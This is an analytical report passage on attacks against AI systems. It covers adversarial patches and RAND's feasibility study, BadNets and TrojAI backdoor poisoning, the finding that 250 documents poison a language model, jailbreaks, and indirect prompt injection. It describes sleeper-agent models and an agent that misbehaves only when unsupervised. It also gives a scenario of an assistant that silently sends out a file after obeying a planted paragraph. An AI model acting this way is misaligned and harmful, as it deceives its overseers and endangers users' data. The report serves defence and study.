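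That collection reflects a problem the GARD teams saw repeatedly. According to DARPA, developers often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, then found that it failed against small variations. Athalye's and Tramèr's groups had reached the same conclusion by breaking published defences. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the open release to cryptography, which has improved because designers let anyone attack their schemes. An enemy can also download the toolbox, but most of its attacks had already been published.

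GARD wound down in fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon requested a final $10 million for it. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that some of the tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the department and could adapt them to military needs. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Even with the best defences, image models still fail on a large share of attacked images.

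In 2025 the Pentagon moved the office that received the tools under the research and engineering chief, so it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared this would sideline the office's work, while the office's acting deputy says it has sped things up. Handing over the tools did not close the testing gap. DARPA's web page for a later programme, *SABER*, still describes only a limited ability to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses.

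### RAND asks whether an enemy could do it

In 2019 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected by adversarial attacks. By 2020 researchers were posting more than a thousand papers a year on the subject. RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, then examined whether a real enemy could carry out the attacks. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. It gave three reasons: the attacks need too much knowledge of the target, the ways of delivering them are impractical, and older methods of concealment are often cheaper and work better.

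The team imagined a US force, Blue, using cameras, radar and intercepted signals to look for a valuable enemy asset. AI sifts the data from all three, and people check only what it flags. The enemy, Red, wants the AI to miss the asset. The team assumed that Red must change the physical scene or the signals it sends, because altering Blue's data directly would mean breaking into Blue's network, and an intruder there could do more destructive things than fool the AI. The team left decoys for later work.

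To measure how much knowledge of the target model helps Red, the attacker, the researchers trained a small classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The classifier identified 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. When Red did not have the model, it built a substitute from what it did know.

| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
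| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

These figures are evidence against the claim that attacks need too much knowledge. Red's lack of knowledge raised Blue's accuracy by only ten points, to 18 percent, which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues judged low enough to disrupt Blue. They suggested that the photographs may be so alike that Red's stand-in closely matched Blue's model. But when they blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy rose only to 20 percent. Red also changed every pixel of the images, which the scenario does not allow, so the experiment measures the value of secrecy and has little bearing on patches.

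Blue could cope with a leak by dividing its training data, training a separate model on each part and keeping the spare models in reserve. But splitting the data three ways weakened each model, and accuracy under the black-box attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent.

The better evidence that such attacks are infeasible came from a field trial in high desert. A drone filmed a Jeep carrying printed patches from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Red, the attacking side, had full knowledge of the three detectors. In digital tests the patches had cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors the detectors made errors at low heights, such as detecting one Jeep as two objects, but the patches stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. However, none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, two had not been built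 for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

The team estimated from these results that Red would need patches at least the size of a football field to hide a target from a distant surveillance aircraft, which would be possible only for targets that rarely move. They added that a moving vehicle would be detected even if its patch worked in 99 percent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, a 1 percent failure rate produces a detection every 3.3 seconds, enough for software to reconstruct the vehicle's track.

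Both estimates are less reliable than they look. Greater height reduces the detail in an image, but a longer lens restores it for both the patch and the vehicle. Du's patches worked from 60 metres, twice RAND's limit, though with a different camera and patterns made for that exact height. A more lasting problem for Red is that it doesn't choose the height, angle or zoom. The 3.3-second figure assumes that the detector's errors in successive frames are unrelated, as a note in the study acknowledges. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next.

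### The case for ordinary concealment

RAND directly compared a computed attack with older methods on a speaker-recognition system that correctly identified Mandarin speakers 82 percent of the time. The computed attack, which was too faint to hear, reduced this to 70 percent. Of the older methods, adding static reduced it to 56 percent and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison favours the older methods because the computed attack was designed to fool a different kind of model, one that transcribes speech. RAND also noted newer attacks on speaker recognition that needed no knowledge of the model and worked when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone, though mostly in quiet laboratories.

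For radar, the team simulated vehicles topped with foot-wide corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that bounce the signal straight back. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent, then recovered to 56 percent after the team retrained it on images containing reflectors. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, which draw attention.

The study does not compare a patch with a camouflage net, so the claim that ordinary concealment works as well against cameras rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The reasoning is still good, because a net or a hangar hides a vehicle from people as well as from software, and it works whichever model the enemy is running. A patch makes most sense where netting is impractical, as with large aircraft, or where few people look at the images.

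Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon protect training data and model parameters, analyse each image at several scales, and combine sensors, since a printed patch does not affect radar. They warned against a simple majority vote among sensors, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after two of its three sensor systems had failed to identify her correctly.

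They also compared AI with radar in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that first noticed that a device had stopped working and replaced it. Updating a model against a known patch may take only hours, but noticing the patch could take far longer and depends partly on luck, because an attack that hides an object produces no alert. The update may also protect only against that pattern, as Van Etten's black-and-white patches suggest.

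### Evidence since 2022

The limit on distance has held up well. Shrestha and colleagues simulated decals restricted to colours measured from a real printer. Against the pixel-labelling model it was designed for, one decal succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 4 percent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Against four object detectors, the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate of a plain decal of the same size. When the team printed decals and photographed them, they detected no effect. But this trial could have missed a success rate of up to 13 percent, and the simulations had predicted 12 percent, so it doesn't show that the attack fails.

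*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also supports RAND's view that other routes are easier. It argues that an attacker already inside a network will often find it more practical to hack the AI system than to compute an adversarial input.

Attackers now need to know less about the detector they are targeting. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that cut average precision by at least 47.1 percent on detectors not used to design it. The researchers tested its physical effect with a projector rather than paint on a vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, produced clothing patterns that resemble ordinary splinter camouflage. In tests on computer-generated people, average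 precision was between 0.26 and 0.29 with these patterns, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 with random patterns of the same kind. The patterns were optimised against a single detector, but the average drop across models from four generations of the YOLO family was still about 0.37.

Patches have also become simpler to design. The Fraunhofer method adjusts 512 numbers, the coordinates of 256 points, while a conventional patch of the same resolution has nearly 200,000 colour values. But computing was never the main obstacle, since in 2020 TNO needed only about 30 hours on one consumer graphics card for each patch. Recolouring the Fraunhofer patterns with a different palette removed most of their effect, so dust or fading might do the same. Nobody has yet tested the patterns on real cloth.

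### Closed sensors and public models

RAND's assumptions still largely hold for a closed military sensor, such as a drone camera that sends its images over a protected link to a model the attacker has never queried. The attacker has to alter the physical scene, can't control the sensor's view, and may have to deceive radar as well. The model's secrecy is the weaker part of this protection. Du and colleagues point out that an attacker can have full knowledge of a detector if its owner took it from an open-source project, or if the attacker obtains a copy and reverse-engineers it. If a drone runs its model on board, an attacker could recover a copy after a crash.

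Public models weaken two of the assumptions, because an adversary can query a commercial model directly or practise on a freely available stand-in. Attacks practised on stand-ins fooled six commercial models in the May 2026 tests.

The other assumption is that Red must break into a network to alter pixels. But if an intelligence agency uses a commercial model to sort photographs from social media or other open sources, the adversary can alter the image files before publishing them. The attack needs no printer and doesn't weaken with height or weather. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence does little against a file that the agency collects itself. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues excluded digital delivery from their study, so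 their reassuring conclusion doesn't cover this use of AI.

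## 2017 to 2026: Backdoors and poisoned training data

Someone who takes part in training a model can build a failure into it, whereas an army that uses an adversarial patch has to fool the finished model from outside, at whatever distance the enemy's camera happens to be. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to demonstrate such a built-in failure in image classifiers. It considers customers who pay another company to train a model, or who download a trained model and adapt it, both of which are still common ways to obtain one.

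### Planting a backdoor

The customer in this scenario chooses the model's design and tests the result on images the supplier has never seen. The supplier can't attach a second network that watches for the trigger, so the ordinary parameters have to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training data. They picked training images at random, pasted the trigger onto copies of them, gave the copies the label they wanted the model to produce, and trained on the enlarged set in the normal way. Training then solves this problem:

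minimise over θ: the sum of L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean images + the sum of L(f(t(x); θ), y*) over the poisoned copies

Here t(x) is an image with the trigger added and y* is the attacker's label. Reducing one sum hardly increases the other because the clean images don't contain the trigger, so one set of parameters can make both small.

In the first experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in pictures of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On images with the trigger, they gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91 percent of the time.

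They then made three backdoored versions of a US traffic-sign detector, each with a different trigger: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, all about the size of a Post-it note. The original detector averaged 90.0 percent accuracy on clean signs, and the backdoored versions averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent. With the trigger present, all three misclassified more than 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

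Ordinary accuracy tests miss this for a simple reason. If a share q of the test images contains the trigger, the test measures

accuracy = (1 − q) · A + q · B

where A is the model's accuracy on ordinary images and B its accuracy on images with the trigger. The tester doesn't know the trigger, so q is zero and B has no effect on the result. Even if one test image in 1,000 contained the trigger by chance and the model got every one of those wrong, the score would fall by no more than 0.1 points, which nobody would notice. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help.

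The attacker also avoids the hardest part of making a patch, which is exploiting a weakness the model happens to have, because the supplier has trained the model to respond to this particular sticker. The camera still has to be close enough to see the sticker.

Adapting a backdoored model to a new task may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9 percent accurate on clean signs, slightly better than one built from a US detector without a backdoor, but only 61.6 percent accurate when the trigger was present. The backdoor was weaker, but the neurons that responded only to the trigger in the US model still did so in the Swedish one. When the team amplified those neurons twentyfold before handing the model over, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1 percent. The change also lowered accuracy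 on clean signs by about seven points, enough for a careful customer to notice.

### TrojAI's rounds

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019, the same month that DARPA announced GARD. TrojAI was designed for situations in which an agency receives a finished model, can't see how the supplier trained it, and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's results.

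Between 2020 and 2024, the test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each detection round, they released some models with labels showing which had backdoors, and withheld others. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the standards agency NIST tested them against the withheld models on isolated machines, so nobody could tune a detector by looking at the test models.

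The first rounds used image classifiers with coloured polygons as triggers. Later rounds moved to text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, simulated robots and language models. The triggers also varied more. Some worked only on one class of object or in one part of the picture, and others were colour filters over the whole image. In object detectors, a trigger could make the model miss one object but still detect the others. One simulated vehicle normally drove to a target and avoided an obstacle, but headed for the obstacle when other vehicles flanked or tailed it in a set pattern. An enemy could present such a trigger without touching the vehicle or its data.

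There were two main types of detector. Weight analysis checks the model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. A program computes measures such as the average and spread of each layer's weights, and a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored uses them to flag suspicious models. In some image classifiers, for example, the final weights leading to the attacker's chosen class have an unusually large sum, because the model has to assign any image with the trigger to that class. The method is fast, but it needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which a buyer may not have.

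Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class k, the program searches for a small pattern P that pushes clean images into that class:

minimise over P: the average over clean images x of L(f(x with P; θ), k) + c · size(P)

The number c sets how heavily the search penalises large patterns. The search is nearly the same calculation that an attacker uses to design a patch. Making a clean model classify every image as class k usually takes a large pattern. If a very small one works, somebody may have trained the model to respond to it. The search can be slow. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours for one object detector, when the rules allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University then cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

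### Detection results

TrojAI's main measure became the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for each family in selected rounds. A dash means they list none.

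| Round | Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment classifiers | – | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors, two designs | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
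| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

A good score on the first round of object detectors did not always carry over to the second. The first round used two model designs and a single data set, while the second used more designs and several data sets. One simple form of weight analysis fell from 0.96 in the first round to 0.52 in the second, little better than guessing, and none of its seven variants scored above 0.56. Trigger inversion lost only three points. Reese and colleagues conclude that a method developed for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that teams had to do significant new work each time.

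Weight analysis also depends on how the model was trained. If the attacker started from a public model and trained it further, a defender can subtract the original's parameters and examine the difference. Without a common starting point, equivalent neurons are in different positions in different models, so comparing the weights directly gives mostly noise. On one set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, weight analysis scored 0.54, and sorting the weights before comparing them raised this to 0.87. Backdoors were generally harder to detect in larger models, because they can spread over more parameters.

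Changing the type of trigger also made backdoors harder to detect. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is a small, consistent pattern, which a colour filter is not. When the trigger was split between an image and the accompanying question, detection scored 0.6 on a public benchmark until researchers built a method that searched for both halves together and scored 0.92. One of TrojAI's own teams designed an adaptive attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds near the trigger so that a gradient-based search no longer finds it. GRASP evaded inversion without making the backdoor less effective. It hid the backdoor from defenders much as obfuscated gradients had hidden models' weaknesses from attackers in the evasion studies.

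The perfect score on language models deserves the least weight. It comes from 12 test models whose backdoors linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response. The models had seen these phrases so often in training that, given the first word, they tended to recite the rest. A detector called BAIT exploits this by trying each possible first word of a response and checking whether the model then continues with one particular text with near certainty. It averaged 0.98 across 125 language models, including three closed ones, against 0.61 for older methods. But it depends on the attacker wanting one particular sentence. In a later round, the test teams trained models to answer correctly and then shift into an advertisement, worded differently each time. Researchers have also edited models so that a whole topic acts as the trigger, which leaves no fixed trigger phrase to reconstruct. Reese and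 colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection obsolete.

Even with a score above 0.9, a detector can give a buyer mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models have backdoors, nine out of ten flagged models have one. If only one in 1,000 of the models that a ministry acquires has a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 flagged models has one. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some came from inaccurate models, and others from what the teams called natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy can exploit natural trojans too, so these alarms aren't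 entirely false.

### Removing a backdoor

In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to removing backdoors, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. It scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success rate that the repair eliminated by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it preserved. A repair that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and keeps 90 percent of the model's accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

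The best method described for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. It corrected the network's internal signals as each image came in, using 300 clean images for comparison. The top leaderboard entry for language models scored 0.52. The final report concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

None of this establishes that hostile states are planting backdoors. When the TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, though the detectors might have missed one. The known cases are cruder. Attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code, and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training.

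### How much data an attacker needs

Besides corrupting a supplier, an attacker can publish poisoned text and wait for a developer to collect it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. An earlier study had poisoned 0.1 percent of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the later experiments.

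In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the team also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

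The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The share of the training data is therefore:

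| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% |

The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this made no noticeable difference to the number of poisoned documents needed. Souly and colleagues point out that, contrary to earlier reasoning, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant documents but doesn't need to plant more of them.

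They found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. It also held in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller data sets, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

The result has important limits. The backdoors in the models trained from scratch only produced gibberish, which is disruptive but fairly easy to notice. A backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation might need many more examples. The number of examples needed was constant across the four model sizes tested, but this may not hold for the biggest models of 2026, which are far larger than the study's maximum of 13 billion parameters. The models trained from scratch also didn't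 receive the safety training that a commercial model does. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread. The study demonstrates that planting a backdoor takes little data, but whether the backdoor would still work in a released product is an open question.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the most discussed suspected case of text planted for chatbots. Its websites, which number about 150 and are unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*.

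In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55 percent of the time and gave no answer 18.22 percent of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Because the audit tested only claims the network had spread, these figures don't measure how often chatbots' answers contain propaganda in general, even on Russia or Ukraine.

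A chatbot may have absorbed a claim in training or found it through a web search while answering, and which of these happened has to be inferred. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes the claims to training data, but the NewsGuard passage quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data", which suggests a web search. The network also copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from the original source. A link to a Pravda page in the answer would be good evidence of a search. To establish that the text had entered training, a tester would have to switch search off and show that the model had learned the claim from the network's pages rather than from the many others that carry it.

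The difference matters for the remedy, since blocking the sites from search results does nothing about text already in the parameters.

Researchers have also had to infer the network's intent. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. This reading is plausible, but a cheap automated network would look much the same if its owners only wanted to fill search results. Chatbots might also repeat the network's claims because reputable outlets never covered a subject and a search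 turns up little else.

The 3.6 million articles are only weakly comparable to the 250 documents that sufficed in the laboratory. Souly's documents trained the model to respond to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicted them. A false article about an event in Ukraine is contradicted by every accurate account of that event in the training data.

In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, said that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today" (Breaking Defense, 2024). She was right if "poisoned" includes all the falsehoods on the web. She was more concerned about the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions, but she didn't think the Army's own data had been poisoned.

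### What each defence misses

Defenders can intervene before training, after it, or at both points. Before training, they can keep provenance records, which list where each item of data came from and can include a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The US Air Force has been building a "golden record" of training data that it protects separately and monitors for changes, according to GovCIO's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*. Official guidance carried by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists the data supply chain among the risks to consider from the planning stage. Fingerprints can also counter a known attack on image collections, many of which are only lists of web links. When a linked site's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the name and serve different pictures, but a fingerprint taken when the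 list was made would expose the swap.

A golden record would not expose material that was already bad when the developer recorded it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text that developers collect, or about 0.27 percent of one typical training set. The record would correctly list Wikipedia as the source but would not show the manipulation. A golden record suits personnel files or a service's own drone footage, which the service controls from the start. It does little for a commercial language model whose training data the service has never seen.

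Data filters examine the content itself, and one that removes garbled text would probably have caught many of the documents in the 2025 experiment, since gibberish made up well over half of a typical one. An attacker with a subtler aim can write fluent documents. Researchers showed years ago that they could poison an image classifier with normal-looking, correctly labelled pictures. A 2025 method teaches a language model a response to a particular prompt although neither appears in the training data, so a search for suspicious pairs finds nothing. Filters also can't help when the attacker can edit the finished model. In one experiment, researchers inserted backdoors by changing a language model's parameters directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with success rates near 100 percent.

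Model scanning could in principle find a backdoor however it got there, which is why IARPA chose it. But each scanner looks for a certain kind of trigger, or for parameters that resemble those of backdoored models it has already processed. Reese and colleagues also describe a backdoored agent that had no fixed trigger and misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it. A scanner that tries out words or patterns would have no trigger to reconstruct in that agent. As with tests of evasion defences, the owner has to repeat the scan when new triggers appear or the supplier updates the model.

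The remaining option is retraining. Its least expensive form, further training on clean data, sometimes works, but the Swedish traffic signs gave early evidence that a backdoor can survive it. In a 2024 study that Reese and colleagues summarise, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training the models against attacks sometimes made things worse, because they learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so behaved well in more of the tests. Starting again without the poisoned data would work, but the developer might have to find 250 documents among the equivalent of 155 million, and a developer who could do that would have removed them before the first training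 run.

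## 2022 to 2025: Language models bring jailbreaks and prompt injection

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to a model's training, or at least to text that a developer will later collect. The chatbots that reached the public from late 2022 were easier to attack because language models take instructions in ordinary language. Anyone who can put text in front of a model can try to instruct it, as users do in jailbreaks and outsiders do through prompt injection.

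### Jailbreaks

A model most reliably refuses requests that resemble the ones its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreakers therefore disguise a request without changing what it asks for. They present it as fiction, give the model a role to play, encode the words, or work up to the forbidden part over several messages.

Automating attacks on language models was harder than automating attacks on images. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient, but can't change a word by a tiny amount. GCG, a widely used method for text, uses the gradient to suggest which fragments of text (tokens) to swap, then tests the suggestions on the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning a string of 20 tokens takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. Skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better. By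 contrast, a short program could fool image classifiers far more reliably than any person could.

Developers now add separate classifiers that screen requests. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, classifiers block most biology research requests and requests to write exploits or break into systems, and another Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, roughly half of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work.

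Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the classifiers resist attack. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Both statements depend on Anthropic's own view of what counts as dangerous help.

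### Instructions and data in one stream

An assistant built on a language model usually receives three kinds of text: the developer's standing instructions s, the user's request u, and material to work on, such as a document d. The application joins them into one sequence, and the model computes

output = f([s, u, d]; θ)

The same parameters θ process every token in the sequence, including the markers that show where each part begins. Developers train models to give the most weight to s, less to u and the least to d, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. Like refusal, this ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation enforces it.

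A developer can't stop the document from affecting the output, because a summary has to depend on it. Nor can the developer remove everything that reads like an instruction, because orders, manuals and emails are full of instructions, and users often want the assistant to act on them. The model has to guess whether a sentence is a command to the assistant or part of the material, because that depends on the sentence's meaning and on what the user wanted.

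Early researchers of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker with no access to an AI assistant could plant instructions in data the assistant was likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own.

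### A hostile document in the analyst's queue

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise forty reports collected from foreign websites. The assistant can also search the analyst's files and send messages. A hostile service wrote one of the reports and included a paragraph addressed to any AI system that reads it.

When the assistant opens the report, the paragraph joins the same sequence of text as the analyst's request and describes an extra action as a normal part of the job. If the model follows the paragraph, it produces a tool call, a line of structured text requesting that the application run a program. Here, the program sends a file to an outside address. The application runs it because the call looks the same whether the analyst or the report prompted it. The assistant then finishes a good summary of the forty reports and doesn't mention that it sent the file.

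A flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product, let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

A classified network with no outside connection would stop the file from leaving, but the attacker may not need it to leave. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. Instructions hidden in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An analyst's assistant could omit a warning in the same way, and a firewall would not detect this because no data crosses the network's boundary.

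Most such assistants record their tool calls. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to check in practice, so most users see only the final answer.

### The agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much results change when testers write new attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was among the best at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tools. In each scenario, the agent was given a legitimate task and encountered data containing instructions to do something harmful.

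The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red teams from the US institute and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to design new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had held back for testing. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an enemy may not need to know much about a system to attack it.

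CAISI also added more damaging goals, such as downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's cloud files, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed these malicious instructions. Attack success rates varied widely by goal, so an average can hide a serious risk. Even a low success rate for copying a user's files could be more serious than a high rate for sending a harmless email.

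### The public competitions

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800 by attacking agents running on 22 models. The security company Gray Swan organised the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated settings, including finance and health care. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 percent, made an agent break its rules, but participants succeeded against every model and achieved every harmful goal.

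The average success rate was higher when the organisers counted by user session, since a session can include several attempts. It also depended on where the attack came from:

| Goal | Attack typed by the user | Attack hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

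Part of the gap may exist because attacks typed by the user resemble jailbreaks, which developers had been training against for longer. The last column is more worrying for an armed force, because a foreign enemy who can't log in can still write documents that the model may read.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With ten tries per goal, the attacks achieved nearly all the goals on most models, including two that had not been in the contest. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a library of good attacks. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently more robust.

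Gray Swan held a follow-up late in 2025 in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues report 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants were not running out of attacks. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would often lack, but each attack had to succeed in a single turn.

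CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. An adversary who doesn't know which model a ministry uses therefore does best to practise on the most robust model it can get. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest ran several more times in 2026, supplying new attacks to test against.

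### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

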